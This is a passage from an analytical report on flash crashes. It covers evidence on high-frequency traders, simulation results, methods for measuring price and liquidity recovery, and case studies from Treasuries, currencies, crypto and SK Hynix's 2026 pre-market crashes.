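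Fixed intervals can hide a quick reversal. They can also obscure a trader's role, because purchases made during the recovery may be counted as part of the crash. High-frequency traders who sold as prices fell and bought as prices recovered would then appear neutral.

A claim about who started most crashes also needs a baseline. According to the December draft, an earlier version of the French study attributed about 70 percent of 65 crashes to high-frequency traders. But the two fast groups made 82 percent of all trades in the French data, so picking a trade at random for each crash would have pointed to a fast trader 82 percent of the time. The 70 percent figure is evidence against fast traders only if a test accounts for how much they normally trade.

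The strongest evidence is that high-frequency traders add to some fast price moves, particularly when many stocks move together. Both datasets support this. Even Brogaard and colleagues, who are the most favorable to these traders, found that they took liquidity in such cases. It is still unclear whether they start the moves. These findings also may not describe current markets well, because the samples with known dates are from 2013 or earlier.

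### What a simulation can show

A simulated market lets researchers rerun a trading day without its high-frequency traders, which is impossible in a real market. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market with 10,000 slow traders and 100 fast ones. It uses an agent-based model, in which each trader follows its own rules and prices result from the traders' combined orders.

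Slow traders enter the market at set intervals. They bet either that the latest price change will continue or that the price will return to the asset's underlying value, and they tend to choose whichever strategy has been more profitable. A fast trader acts only when the last price change exceeds its own threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 20 percent. It then buys or sells with equal probability, places its order close to the best available price, and cancels any unfilled part after one session.

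Jacob Leal and colleagues ran the model 50 times, with 1,200 one-minute sessions in each run. They defined a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 percent that reversed within 30 minutes. The model produced an average of 8.8 crashes per run with the fast traders and none without them.

The fast traders in effect toss a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, but those who are active can still all sell at once, because their thresholds let only a few of them trade after a small price change. A change of 1 percent activates about five of the 100 fast traders, and the chance that all five sell is 1 in 32. A change of 10 percent activates about 50, who will split almost evenly between buying and selling. A crash can therefore start when a few fast traders happen to sell together while the order book is thin. The large fall then activates many more, about half of whom buy.

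The model also allowed a controlled test of cancellations. When the fast traders left unfilled orders in the book for 20 sessions instead of one, the average number of crashes per run fell from 8.8 to 1. In real markets, traders who cancel quickly differ in many other ways, so this effect is very hard to isolate.

The simulation shows that these rules are enough to produce flash crashes, but it can't show that real crashes happen this way, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Each run lasts 1,200 minutes, or about three trading days, so the simulated market has nearly three crashes of 5 percent or more every day. The slow traders' orders cluster around the last price and fill gaps in the order book, while the fast traders' orders use up existing orders and widen the gaps. Removing the fast traders therefore removes this style of trading along with their speed, and the comparison can't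 separate their effects.

The slow-only market also has no fund with 75,000 contracts to sell, so the absence of crashes there doesn't show that slow traders can't cause one. Such a model is more useful for suggesting tests to run on real data. For example, if the model is right, bids should already be thin just before fast traders' sell orders bunch together, and an analyst with labeled orders could check this.

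### Records that name the trader

Ordinary trade and quote data can't settle any of the three claims because they don't identify the traders. Several restricted records identify them in varying detail.

| Record | What it shows about the trader | Who can use it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq research data | Whether each side of a trade was one of 26 high-frequency firms | Academics who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Banks' fast trading, and trades on other exchanges |
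| French research data | One of three classes of trader, and the type of account | Researchers, through a European database | Individual identities |
| CME trade records used for May 6, 2010 | The buyer's and seller's accounts | Regulators and a few researchers, in confidence | Orders that never traded |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | The broker and account behind each order | The SEC, the exchanges and FINRA | Futures, and older data |

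The Consolidated Audit Trail comes closest to providing the data needed to decide whether automated trading caused a crash. The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it in 2012, after regulators were slow to reconstruct the crash of May 6, 2010. It records each order in US-listed stocks and options from entry, through any changes, to execution or cancellation. Regulators can use it to see who sent the first large order in a crash, who sold during the fall, and who canceled bids beforehand.

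The audit trail doesn't cover futures, so it would not contain the E-mini sale of May 6, 2010. An account number also doesn't show whether a person or a program made a decision, or which of a firm's many programs did. Investigators need the firm's own logs to determine that. Outside researchers can't use the audit trail because access is restricted to regulatory work.

Cost-saving changes in 2026 include deleting audit trail data more than three years old. Research on flash crashes usually takes longer than that. Kirilenko and colleagues published their study of the May 2010 crash in 2017, and the French study used data that were seven years old. The audit trail's records of January 28, 2021, when the cluster of mini flash crashes occurred in American Airlines' stock, are now well past the three-year limit. If they have been deleted, it may never be possible to identify the traders behind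 those events.

Because the archive covers only three years, researchers also can't use it to identify the traders in a comparison of years as far apart as 2014 and 2021. SEC staff could reduce this loss by saving the full order records for a few minutes around each large crash, along with a random sample of ordinary periods for comparison. They would have to choose which records to save before the three years are up. Outside analysts can help them choose by promptly publishing lists of crashes with exact times and stock symbols.

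### Systems that learn or use language models

No known flash crash has been traced to a trading system that learns from its results or relies on a language model. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the data with labeled traders predate language-model traders, and none of the labels distinguish learning systems from programs with fixed rules.

The main worry about these systems is herding. If many firms rely on the same few models, or on models trained on similar data, their programs could all sell at once. This is a form of the amplification claim, and supporting it would require evidence that accounts using the same model sell together more often than other accounts facing the same news and prices. Simultaneous selling alone is not enough, because the fast traders in the simulation by Jacob Leal and colleagues sometimes sold together by chance, even though they had no common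 forecast.

Experiments in which language models trade with one another have the same limits as that simulation. They can show whether particular models herd under particular instructions, but not how often real firms give such instructions or whether those firms' trades are large enough to move a price. Official warnings about herding describe what could happen, so an analyst should not enter them in a crash record as evidence that herding occurred.

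To trace a crash to a learning system, investigators would need to find the account, and the firm would also need to have kept the exact version of the system that was running, everything it received, and each order it sent. Investigators can check a fixed program by feeding in the day's data again and seeing whether the same orders come out. But a system that has retrained since the crash may respond differently, and a language model may give different answers to the same input.

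## Measuring how long recovery takes

A flash crash can hurt investors for as long as prices and liquidity stay disturbed, whatever caused it. "The stock recovered in two minutes" is ambiguous because the price, the spread (the gap between the best bid and best offer) and the depth (the number of shares waiting at or near the best prices) recover at different speeds.

Suppose a stock has a best bid of $49.99 and a best offer of $50.01, with 1,000 shares waiting at each. It crashes to $49.50, and a minute later it trades at $49.98. The price has almost recovered, but if the best bid is now $49.90 and the best offer $50.06, the spread is eight times as wide as before. And if only 200 shares are waiting at each price, the next large sell order could start another fall. By contrast, after large orders wipe out part of the order book, the spread closes again but the price typically doesn't return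 all the way, according to *The limit order book on different time scales* (2007).

### The recovery ratio

The usual measure for prices is the recovery ratio from the first section, which is the share of the move that has reversed. If a stock falls from $50.00 to $49.50 and then trades at $49.90, the ratio is (49.90 − 49.50) ÷ (50.00 − 49.50), or 0.8. A ratio of 0 means the price is still at its low, and 1 means a full recovery. A trade at $50.10 gives 1.2. A trade at $49.40 gives −0.2, because the price has kept falling.

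Some negative values come from the rule for deciding when a crash has ended. Braun and colleagues end a crash when the price reverses or when one second passes without a trade, whichever comes first. The one-second gap ended 22 percent of their events. If a stock stops trading for 1.2 seconds and then falls further, this rule counts a finished crash and an aftershock, although it could equally be one crash with a break in it. An analyst should keep the negative values and say which rule produced them. The tick-sequence method that Desagre and colleagues introduced in 2025 helps because it gives each crash an exact end.

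A single trade can also make a recovery look better than it is. After a crash the spread is wide, so a sale at the bid followed by a small purchase at the offer looks like a price jump even if nobody has raised a bid. In the four volatile months that Golub and colleagues studied, the national spread averaged 0.58 percent of the price in the minute after a mini flash crash. One purchase across a spread that wide would reverse 72 percent of a fall that barely met the 0.8 percent size test. Measuring recovery with the midpoint between the best bid and best offer avoids most of this problem.

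The analyst then has to choose whether to measure recovery in trades or in clock time. Braun and colleagues count trades, which makes busy and quiet stocks easier to compare. Counting trades also works with their one-second time stamps, because the data list the trades in the right order. But 100 trades can take very different amounts of time, so an analyst needs clock time to judge whether a person had time to act. The average crash in Golub's sample had 19 trades in 413 milliseconds, and at that pace 100 trades take about two seconds. In a thinly traded stock, they could take hours.

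Measured recovery time also depends on the threshold, the share of the fall that the price must regain. Common choices are 50, 80 and 100 percent. Any fixed threshold below 100 percent allows a larger remaining gap after a larger crash. At 80 percent, a $50 stock counts as recovered when it is still 10 cents short after a 50-cent fall, or $1 short after a $5 fall. Reporting the remaining gap as a percentage of the starting price shows this difference.

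### How often prices came back

Braun and colleagues followed their 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008 for 100 trades each. About 25 percent had almost recovered, meaning a ratio of at least 0.8, after a single trade. Fewer than 40 percent recovered completely within the 100 trades. The paper doesn't define "completely", but its charts use the 0.8 threshold, so it may mean a ratio of at least 0.8. From about the 30th trade onward, the share of events with a ratio of 0.2 or less stayed at about 30 percent.

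The one-trade recoveries surprised Braun and colleagues because large orders usually have a lasting effect on the price. One possible explanation is that many of these crashes happened on one exchange while the price elsewhere hardly moved, as in the sweep orders that Golub and colleagues described. The next trade on that exchange would then be near the normal price.

After price falls, the share of events in which the price had almost recovered dipped for about five trades before it began to rise. Braun and colleagues suggest that about 2 percent of events had an aftershock, in which the price resumed its fall. They saw no such dip after upward spikes.

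Henrichs and colleagues calculated the same ratio for 2014 and 2021 and found a similar pattern. Most prices stayed at or near their extreme right after the event, and a few recovered after one trade. The share with almost no recovery fell at first and then stayed roughly constant between the 50th and 100th trades, so they concluded that the outcome is settled within 50 to 100 trades. That is probably right for the group as a whole, but the share could also stay constant if some stocks were recovering while others slipped back.

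In 2021, upward spikes reversed less often than falls did. Henrichs and colleagues suggest that traders were willing to keep buying at higher prices because the market was rising that year. This is hard to test with their sample, since 30 percent of the year's events were in American Airlines stock on January 28.

Many events counted as mini flash crashes therefore fail the reversal test for a flash crash. In the 2007 and 2008 data, the 30 percent of events with a ratio of 0.2 or less clearly fail, which removes about 1,660 of the 5,529. The events that almost recovered, at most about 40 percent, clearly pass. The remaining 30 percent or more have ratios between 0.2 and 0.8, and the published figures don't show how many of them got past 0.5. So the sample probably contains between 2,200 and 3,900 flash crashes, before any check for news. Some of the events that failed may have recovered after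 the 100th trade, but a recovery that takes hours is hard to call a reversal of a two-second crash.

A rule that counts only price moves that reversed can't show how often crashes recover. The FCA's count of 40 UK events, from Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues' *How do participants behave during Flash events?* (2018), uses such a rule.

### Crashes that don't recover while anyone is watching

To calculate an average recovery time, an analyst has to decide how to treat crashes in which the price hadn't recovered when the data ended. Dropping them makes recovery look too fast, because slow recoveries are the most likely to be cut off. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, keeps these cases and uses what is known about them. If the data ended after 60 seconds and a stock had not yet recovered, the analyst records its recovery time as more than 60 seconds.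 Statisticians call such a case censored.

The table follows each of five invented crashes until the price has recovered by 50 percent, or for 300 seconds if it has not. The last column uses the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate the share of crashes that have not yet recovered. At each recovery, the method multiplies the previous share by the fraction of crashes under observation that have still not recovered.

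| Crash | Last observed | What happened | Crashes still under observation | Estimated share not yet recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | Recovered | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 40 seconds | Recovered | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| C | 60 seconds | Market closed | 3 | 60% |
| D | 120 seconds | Recovered | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| E | 300 seconds | Observation ended | 1 | 30% |

The median recovery time is 120 seconds, when the share still unrecovered first falls to 50 percent or less. Excluding C and E leaves recovery times of 10, 40 and 120 seconds, with a median of 40 seconds. Treating C and E as if they had recovered when observation stopped gives a median of 60 seconds, half the estimate that uses all the information.

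The method assumes that when observation of a crash ends before the price recovers, the reason is unrelated to how fast the price would have recovered. The market's daily close usually meets this condition. A second crash in the same stock or a trading pause does not, because both are more likely when the price is recovering poorly.

Panayi and Peters (2014), in *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations*, applied this approach to the spread. They used 82 days of orders in Alstom, a French engineering company, on the Chi-X exchange in early 2012. They started a clock whenever the spread rose above 3 cents, its median on the first day, and stopped it when the spread came back. If that had not happened a minute before the close, they treated the case as censored. Their model finds the parameters that make the observed times most likely, using:

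**likelihood = product of f(recovery time) over recovered cases × product of S(time observed) over censored cases**

Here f is the probability density of recovering at a given time, and S is the probability of taking longer than that. A censored case therefore raises the estimated recovery time without requiring a made-up end time.

The model also relates the recovery time to the state of the order book:

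**log(recovery time) = weighted sum of order-book measures + random error**

Because of the logarithm, each measure multiplies the recovery time. If a wider starting spread adds 0.3 to the sum, the expected recovery time grows by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. Panayi and Peters found that wider spreads took longer to close and recovery was faster when the spread had crossed the threshold several times in the previous second. The full model explained over 15 percent of the variation on many days. But the weights changed from day to day, so a model fitted on one day can't reliably predict recovery times on the next.

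Most of these episodes were ordinary fluctuations that lasted milliseconds. An analyst would need a much higher threshold to study crashes, and Panayi and Peters suggest that a regulator might want one. Their model also assumes that every spread eventually closes. That assumption looks wrong for prices, given the 30 percent of mini flash crashes that barely recovered. It's safer to report the median and the share that had not recovered by the end of the window than to estimate an average, which depends on what happens after the window ends.

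A cutoff on recovery time can distort a comparison, as in the simulation by Jacob Leal and colleagues. Flash crashes lasted 14 minutes on average when fast traders canceled unfilled orders after one session and 24 minutes when they left them in place for 20 sessions, because old orders near the crash price slowed the recovery. But a fall counted as a flash crash only if it recovered within 30 minutes, so the averages leave out the slowest recoveries and the real difference may be larger than 10 minutes. Crashes also dropped from 8.8 to 1 per run when orders stayed in place longer, but some of that drop might come from falls that recovered too slowly to count.

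### Spreads and depth after a crash

The same approach works for any measure of liquidity. *Designating market maker behaviour in Limit Order Book markets* (2015) describes the threshold exceedance duration, the time from when a measure becomes worse than a chosen level until it returns to it. An analyst could use it to measure how long the spread stays above 10 cents, or how long fewer than 500 shares are available at the best bid.

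Liquidity comes back quickly after ordinary orders. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders*, studied stocks on the Shenzhen exchange in 2003 and found that spread and depth returned to average within 20 updates of the best quotes. This held even for orders that used up more than one price level. But one of their two example stocks had about 26,000 such orders that year, or roughly 100 a day, so these were routine trades, not crashes.

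Recovery takes much longer after large price moves. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (Tóth, Kertész and Farmer, 2009) examined 289 moves in 12 London stocks from 2000 to 2002. Each move was over 2 percent and more than six times the stock's normal volatility for that time of day. Volatility peaked at about 12 times its normal level, and the spread at about three times. After price falls, the number of waiting bids dropped to about half its usual level and recovered slowly.

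The excess volatility and spread faded roughly as a power law:

**excess after t minutes ≈ excess after one minute × t^−0.38**

Under this rule, the excess halves each time t grows about sixfold. If the spread is three times normal after one minute, the excess is twice the normal spread. It halves by about the sixth minute and halves again by about the 38th, and after two hours the spread is still about a third wider than normal. Volatility fades at the same rate but starts from a much higher peak. If it is 12 times normal after one minute, it takes about nine hours to fall to twice normal, while the spread gets there in six minutes. (These examples extend the formula somewhat beyond the data, and Tóth and colleagues note that it fits the spread less well at long times.)

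Nervous traders may be only part of the reason recovery is slow, because an order book takes time to refill even when nobody is afraid. Tóth and colleagues simulated a market in which orders arrive and disappear at random, then removed a block of orders to create a price jump. The spread and volatility again recovered slowly, with an exponent of about 0.5 instead of 0.38. A study of 23 Shenzhen stocks, *Order flow dynamics around extreme price changes on an emerging stock market* (2010), found the same kind of slow decay, though mostly faster than in London.

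These large moves took up to two hours, and many never reversed, so they are only a rough guide to flash crashes. The most direct evidence on mini flash crashes comes from Golub and colleagues, who compared the 60 seconds before and after each of their 5,140 events.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National spread, as a share of price | 0.24% | 0.58% | +142% |
| Spread on the exchange where the crash happened | 0.46% | 1.32% | +188% |
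| Shares at the national best bid | 1,575 | 1,272 | −19% |
| Shares at the national best offer | 1,323 | 1,210 | −9% |
| Shares at the best bid on that exchange | 1,197 | 870 | −27% |

The paper reports the last change as 37.51 percent, apparently because it divides by the later figure. The spreads were still wide when the 60 seconds ended, so they took more than a minute to recover, but the study doesn't show how much longer. The share of national quotes in which the best bid equaled or exceeded the best offer, another sign of disorder, recovered sooner. It jumped from 8 percent to 24 percent and then averaged 8 percent over the following minute. Golub and colleagues counted the spread as zero for those quotes, which probably makes the widening right after the crash look smaller than it was.

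The depth figures mix falls with upward spikes, which made up slightly more than half of the events. A fall uses up bids and a spike uses up offers, so averaging them understates the loss of depth on the affected side. A new study should report falls and spikes separately.

Aquilina and colleagues provide clearer evidence that depth recovers after price. In their 40 UK events, the order book was still thin when prices began to reverse, and it stayed thin after the events ended. The recovery took much longer than the original move. In most cases, high-frequency firms took longer than investment banks to return their orders at the best prices to normal levels, especially in heavily traded stocks.

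In crashes lasting under a second, high-frequency firms canceled their orders near the best price and put them back only after the pressure had eased. In longer crashes they kept offering to trade, but at prices further away. An analyst who counted all waiting orders could therefore conclude that depth had recovered when very few shares were available near the current price. To avoid this error, analysts should measure depth within a stated distance of the midpoint, such as 0.1 percent.

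All of these measures need a normal level to compare against. Henrichs and colleagues found that the spread may already be widening in the minute before a crash, so treating that minute as normal would make the recovery look too fast. Tóth and colleagues instead used the average for the same time of day over the previous 60 days. This also accounts for the wide spreads just after the market opens, which would narrow even without a crash.

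### When trading pauses

Recovery time includes any trading pause. The stock in the earlier example last traded at $25.20 before dropping to its lower price band at $23.75. After 15 seconds at the band, it paused for five minutes and reopened at $24.60, a recovery ratio of 0.59. Two minutes later it traded at $24.95, a ratio of 0.83.

The stock took 7 minutes and 15 seconds to recover by 80 percent, but people could trade for only 2 minutes and 15 seconds of that. It passed 50 percent at the reopening, 5 minutes and 15 seconds after reaching the band. Once the pause began, it could not have reached 50 percent any sooner, however many buyers were waiting. In trade time, the reopening auction may count as a single trade, which makes the recovery look almost instant. An analyst should report both the total time and the time when trading in the stock was open. Otherwise, stocks that paused will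 seem to recover more slowly than those that didn't, whether or not pauses help.

It's also useful to measure what happened after the reopening separately:

**recovery since reopening = (price now − reopening price) ÷ (price at the start − reopening price)**

For this stock the result is (24.95 − 24.60) ÷ (25.20 − 24.60), or 0.58. The auction reversed 59 percent of the original fall, and two minutes of ordinary trading reversed 58 percent of what was left. If the reopening price is very close to the starting price, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless, so the analyst should record that the stock recovered at the auction.

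Sometimes the auction price is below the band. If the stock reopened at $23.00, the ratio measured from $23.75 would be −0.52. The band had prevented trades at lower prices, so buyers and sellers had never settled on $23.75 as a low. In that case it makes more sense to record $23.00 as the low and restart the recovery clock at the reopening. The spread and depth clocks should also start at the reopening, because a stock has no ordinary best bid and offer during a pause.

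When only one exchange pauses trading, prices from other exchanges may not be a reliable way to fill the gap. The FCA's *Catching a falling knife* looked at sharp falls that triggered a five-minute auction on the London Stock Exchange while other UK venues were free to keep trading. Trading largely stopped on those venues too, with few shares on offer and wide spreads. In such a market, a few small trades could make the price appear to recover, or to fall further, before most investors had returned.

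## Covering markets that SEC records leave out

The SEC's public files and the exchanges' pause reports cover US-listed stocks and funds. They leave out government bonds, currencies, foreign stocks, index futures such as the E-mini and nearly all crypto trading, and some of the largest flash crashes since 2010 happened in those markets. No agency keeps a list of these crashes, so an analyst has to assemble one from official studies, exchange notices and news reports. A crash that spread through three markets should count as one crash.

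### US Treasuries, October 15, 2014

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Eastern time, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the note's price spiked upward by roughly 1.4 percent. That is tiny compared with Accenture's fall to one cent, but the note is one of the most heavily traded securities in the world. Over the whole day, the yield moved across a range of 0.37 points. In a joint staff report published in July 2015, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC found only three days since 1998 with a larger range, all driven by major policy announcements.

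Weak retail sales figures released at 8:30 that morning help explain why yields were already falling, but not the drop and rebound that began an hour later. The staff found no single cause.

Trading never stopped. Principal trading firms, which use fast programs to trade with their own money, kept their spreads narrow but offered to trade smaller amounts. Bank dealers widened their spreads, and some briefly stopped offering bonds for sale. The staff could tell these groups apart only because trading platforms and CME provided records that identified the firms.

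### Sterling in 2016 and the yen in 2019

Just after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar, most of it within about a minute, and regained much of the loss within minutes. According to a January 2017 study by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, a combination of factors caused the fall, including the time of day, automatic selling to hedge options, and stop-loss orders. Staff on duty at that hour were often less experienced and had lower risk limits. A news story that looked bad for sterling appeared at about the same time and may have added to the fall.

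CME's automatic controls paused sterling futures early in the crash, while trading in the currency itself continued. Some firms use the futures price to set their own quotes, and the BIS study suggests that they pulled back from trading when that price disappeared. The pause may therefore have deepened the crash, whereas a CME pause in May 2010 may have helped to end one.

Even the size of the fall is uncertain, because currency markets have no consolidated tape. News reports that morning put it between about 6 percent and almost 10 percent, depending on the price feed.

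The yen jumped at about 9:30 a.m. Sydney time on January 3, 2019, a public holiday in Japan. The dollar fell from nearly 109 yen to below 105 within minutes and was soon back above 107. The recovery ratio was only a little over one half, based on those rounded prices. The Reserve Bank of Australia examined the episode in its February 2019 *Statement on Monetary Policy*. The usual explanation is that many Japanese individuals had borrowed to bet against the yen, and their brokers' systems closed those bets as losses grew. Apple had warned of weak sales about an hour earlier, so it is also arguable whether the episode passes the news test.

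### Crypto, October 10–11, 2025

Much crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. Traders deposit only part of a position's value. Suppose someone deposits $1,000 and buys $10,000 of bitcoin contracts. A 10 percent fall would use up the deposit, so the venue's program starts selling the position before then, which is called a forced liquidation. If the price has fallen 15 percent by the time the sale goes through, the loss is $1,500, and an insurance fund usually covers the $500 that the deposit doesn't. If the fund can't, the program closes profitable positions on the other side of the market, a step called auto-deleveraging. A trader who hedged carefully can lose half of the hedge this way without any person deciding it.

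On the afternoon of October 10, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000. CoinGlass, a crypto data company, counted more than $19 billion of liquidated positions across about 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one liquidation per second. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on a public blockchain, used auto-deleveraging across accounts for the first time in more than two years.

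Bitcoin's drop on October 10 fails two of the four tests for a flash crash. It had an obvious cause, and the price had recovered only around 40 percent of the loss by the next day, when it was about $112,000. USDe, a token designed to stay at $1, is a better candidate for that day's entry than Bitcoin or crypto as a whole. It traded at about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to $1 elsewhere, and then recovered. Binance later paid about $283 million to customers who lost money using USDe and two similar tokens as collateral.

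### SK Hynix, July 28 and August 6, 2026

Shares of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker, trade mainly on the Korea Exchange (KRX). Since March 2025 they have also traded on Nextrade, an alternative venue with a pre-market session from 8:00 to 8:50 a.m. Nextrade matches orders continuously from the start of the session, without an opening auction. Early in the session, so few people are trading that one order can set the price. The only fixed limit on how far the price can fall is Korea's daily limit, which stops a stock from trading more than 30 percent above or below its previous close.

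On July 28, one share traded at 1,272,000 won just after the opening, down from the previous close of 1,816,000 won, according to Herald Business' *Anomalous pre-market trade triggers W80b in forced liquidations*. Buyers quickly brought the price back to normal.

The damage occurred in a perpetual contract linked to the stock, which the company Trade.xyz had designed and which traded on Hyperliquid. The contract took its reference price from an oracle, a program that relays outside prices, and the oracle passed on the price of the one-share trade unfiltered. The contract fell about 17.9 percent. According to Lee (2026), it reached a low of $927 and recovered within about two minutes.

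Those two figures imply that the contract stood at about $1,129 beforehand. At Lee's exchange rate that is 1.66 million won, 9 percent below the previous close in Seoul, so traders had probably marked the stock down overnight. Compared with that price, the single share sold 23 percent too low, rather than the 30 percent measured from the close.

In those two minutes the venue's program closed positions worth about $57.4 million. The blockchain data company Allium counted about 960 affected accounts, according to 金融界's *1股SK海力士触发6000万美元爆仓后，韩国Nextrade紧急叫停盘前极限价格下单* (2026). The $57.4 million is the size of the positions. A 17.9 percent fall on that amount costs the holders roughly $10 million to $13 million. Trade.xyz promised to compensate the losses in full and called this a one-time measure.

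Another crash followed nine days later, on August 6. Kim (2026) reports in *SK Hanik Hits 'Daily Lower Limit' Again on NXT... VI Triggered* that SK Hynix traded on NXT at 1,168,000 won at 8:00 a.m., 30 percent below its previous close of 1,668,000. After a two-minute interruption the stock was down only 3 to 4 percent, a recovery ratio of nearly 0.9, and it ended the session down about 2 percent, a ratio of 0.93. Later that morning it fell as much as 9.8 percent on the KRX, but that was an ordinary response to a weak day for US stocks.

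The news coverage needs checking before it goes into a dataset. Kim reports 11 trades, while the other articles report 11 shares. In *SK海力士盘前一度跌停30%，Nextrade宣布将引入波动熔断机制*, 龙 gives a previous close of 1,688,000 won, which would make the fall 30.8 percent, more than the daily limit allows.

The second crash did far less damage to the linked contract. Allium puts the liquidations on Hyperliquid at $230,132, less than half a percent of the July figure. Its head of research said the earlier liquidations had already closed most of the positions held with borrowed money. That is plausible, so the small loss is not evidence that anyone had fixed the problem.

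#### Why the controls didn't prevent either crash

Korean venues use volatility interruptions, which stop normal trading in one stock for about two minutes. A dynamic interruption triggers when a price differs from the last trade by 3 or 6 percent. A static one triggers when a price is 10 percent or more from a fixed reference, such as the previous close. In April 2025 Nextrade had only the dynamic kind, according to Asia Business Daily's *Two Exchanges... Volatility Mitigation Mechanisms Becoming Ineffective*. The first trade of a session has no earlier trade that morning to compare with, which would explain why the interruption on August 6 came after the 30 percent fall.

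That interruption was more likely a plain halt than the two-minute auction several reports describe. Asia Business Daily calls Nextrade's dynamic interruption a halt, and 서울신문's *‘하닉 1주 하한가’ 막는다…NXT, 급등락 땐 2분간 주문 모아 거래* (2026) lists the change from halt to auction among the reforms still to come at the end of August.

From August 12, Nextrade banned pre-market orders at the exact limit prices to guard against typing errors. As reported, the ban still allowed orders slightly inside the limit. The main reform, planned for September 14, was a static interruption that would send any order 10 percent or more from the previous close into a two-minute auction. Had it been in place on August 6, it would have sent any sell order at or below 1,501,200 won to auction before it could trade.

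The static interruption started on Nextrade on the planned day, at least in the evening session. 세계일보's *KRX 애프터마켓 개장 첫날, 변동성완화장치 무더기 발동*, a Yonhap news agency report, records that it fired there five times on September 14, four of them in shares of the biotechnology company ImmuneOncia. No known report shows it firing in the morning session, where both crashes happened. That session still opens with continuous matching, and Nextrade aims to introduce an opening auction on January 18, 2027, according to 김's *넥스트레이드, 내년 1월 18일 단일가매매 도입 추진…주가 급변 방지*.

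Nobody has publicly established whether a person or a program sent the orders, or whether they were mistakes. Some people in the Korean securities industry worry that someone could set off liquidations on purpose. That would have cost little, since selling one share at the July 28 low brought in only 544,000 won (about $370) less than selling it at the previous close. If the oracle had ignored trades of fewer than, say, 100 shares, it would have skipped both crashes.

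### The cases side by side

| Event | Move | Time to the extreme | Recovery | Controls in force | Human action | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasuries, 2014 | Yield down 0.16 points, price up about 1.4% | About 6 minutes | Full, by 9:45 a.m. | CME's limits on futures; trading never stopped | Dealers widened spreads; how much people decided is unclear | Joint staff report |
| Sterling, 2016 | −9% against the dollar | About a minute | Much of it within minutes | CME paused futures, not the currency | Some firms stopped quoting | BIS study |
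| Yen, 2019 | Dollar −4% | Minutes | Slightly over half, soon after | Brokers' loss limits, which forced sales | None known | Reserve Bank of Australia |
| Bitcoin, 2025 | −14% | Most of it within an hour of the news | About 40% by the next day | Liquidation and auto-deleveraging | Binance compensated some customers, mostly over other tokens | CoinGlass, Binance |
| SK Hynix, July 28 | −30%; linked contract −17.9% | One trade | About two minutes in the contract | 30% daily limit; liquidation | Trade.xyz promised compensation | Herald Business |
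| SK Hynix, August 6 | −30% | One opening price | Nearly 90% after the interruption | 30% daily limit; dynamic interruption | Nextrade banned limit-price orders | Kim, 金融界 |

Five of the six events fall between about 9:00 and 11:10 p.m. Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), after US stock markets have closed and before most of Asia is at work. The sixth, the Treasury spike, came on a very busy New York morning, but waiting orders had become scarce then too.

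More trading now happens outside regular hours, when markets are thin. Financial News' *I’ll Buy Samsung Electronics and SK hynix on My Way to Work* (2026) puts Nextrade's pre-market trading at 1.02 trillion won a day in early May, seven times the December level. US overnight stock trading is only about 0.9 percent of share volume but is growing quickly, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026).

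Thin order books can inflate a count of volatility interruptions, as happened when the KRX opened its own evening session on September 14. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* reports 1,637 interruptions in four hours, against 400 in that day's regular session. One company, SG Healthcare, had 19 interruptions on total trading of 3.26 million won, or about $2,200, according to 김 in *KRX 애프터마켓 첫날부터 VI 폭증…정규장 4배 웃돌아*. Yet by the KRX's average measure, prices swung less in the evening than during the day, the opposite of what the interruption counts would suggest.

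Forced selling drove or deepened most of these events, but where it occurred varied. In sterling and the yen, stop-loss orders and margin rules forced sales of the falling currency itself. On July 28, the forced selling was in the derivative, and the stock's 30 percent fall did not depend on it. The evidence of forced trading is weaker for Treasuries.

The missing controls also differ. Sterling had a pause in one market but none in a related market. Korea's two stock venues have the same gap, since an interruption on the KRX does not carry over to Nextrade. *오후 8시까지 주식거래 첫 주 5.7조원 몰렸다…개장 직후 VI는 숙제* (송, 2026) lists this among the problems still open in September. The perpetual contract had many automatic controls, but they relied on a bad price and caused most of the harm.

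### Who holds the missing data

| Body | What it publishes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC | Weekly futures positions by type of trader; special reports; enforcement orders | Anything within the day |
| CME | Time-stamped order-book data, for a fee; its rules on pauses and price limits | Who traded |
| Treasury, with FINRA | Joint staff reports; trading totals; since March 2024, end-of-day records of trades in the newest notes and bonds | Waiting orders and traders' names |
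| Central banks and the BIS | Studies of major events; a survey of currency trading every three years | A continuous record of trades |
| European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Regular risk reports and occasional studies | Transaction reports, which stay with regulators |
| Crypto venues | Trades and often liquidations, mostly free | Real identities; on some venues, many of the liquidations |

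CME's data are the best starting point for a count, because the drift-burst test already works on futures and the rules for stocks need little change. Crashes are hardest to count in currencies, because official studies cover enormous moves, such as those in sterling and the yen, but not a 1 percent drop that lasts 20 seconds.

Hyperliquid is unusually open because its ledger shows each liquidation and the account behind it. This let Allium count 960 accounts within days, which no outsider could do for a US stock.

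Rules that depend on busy trading, such as those of Nanex and the FCA, would miss a 30 percent fall in one trade. For thin sessions, an analyst needs a separate rule based on distance from a reference price, and should record the number of shares in each event so that readers can exclude one-share trades. There may be many of these trades. *프리마켓 키웠더니 이상체결 속출···투자자 보호 '빨간불'* (문, 2026) describes one-share opening trades at the limit as a problem since Nextrade's early days.

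### Counting each event once

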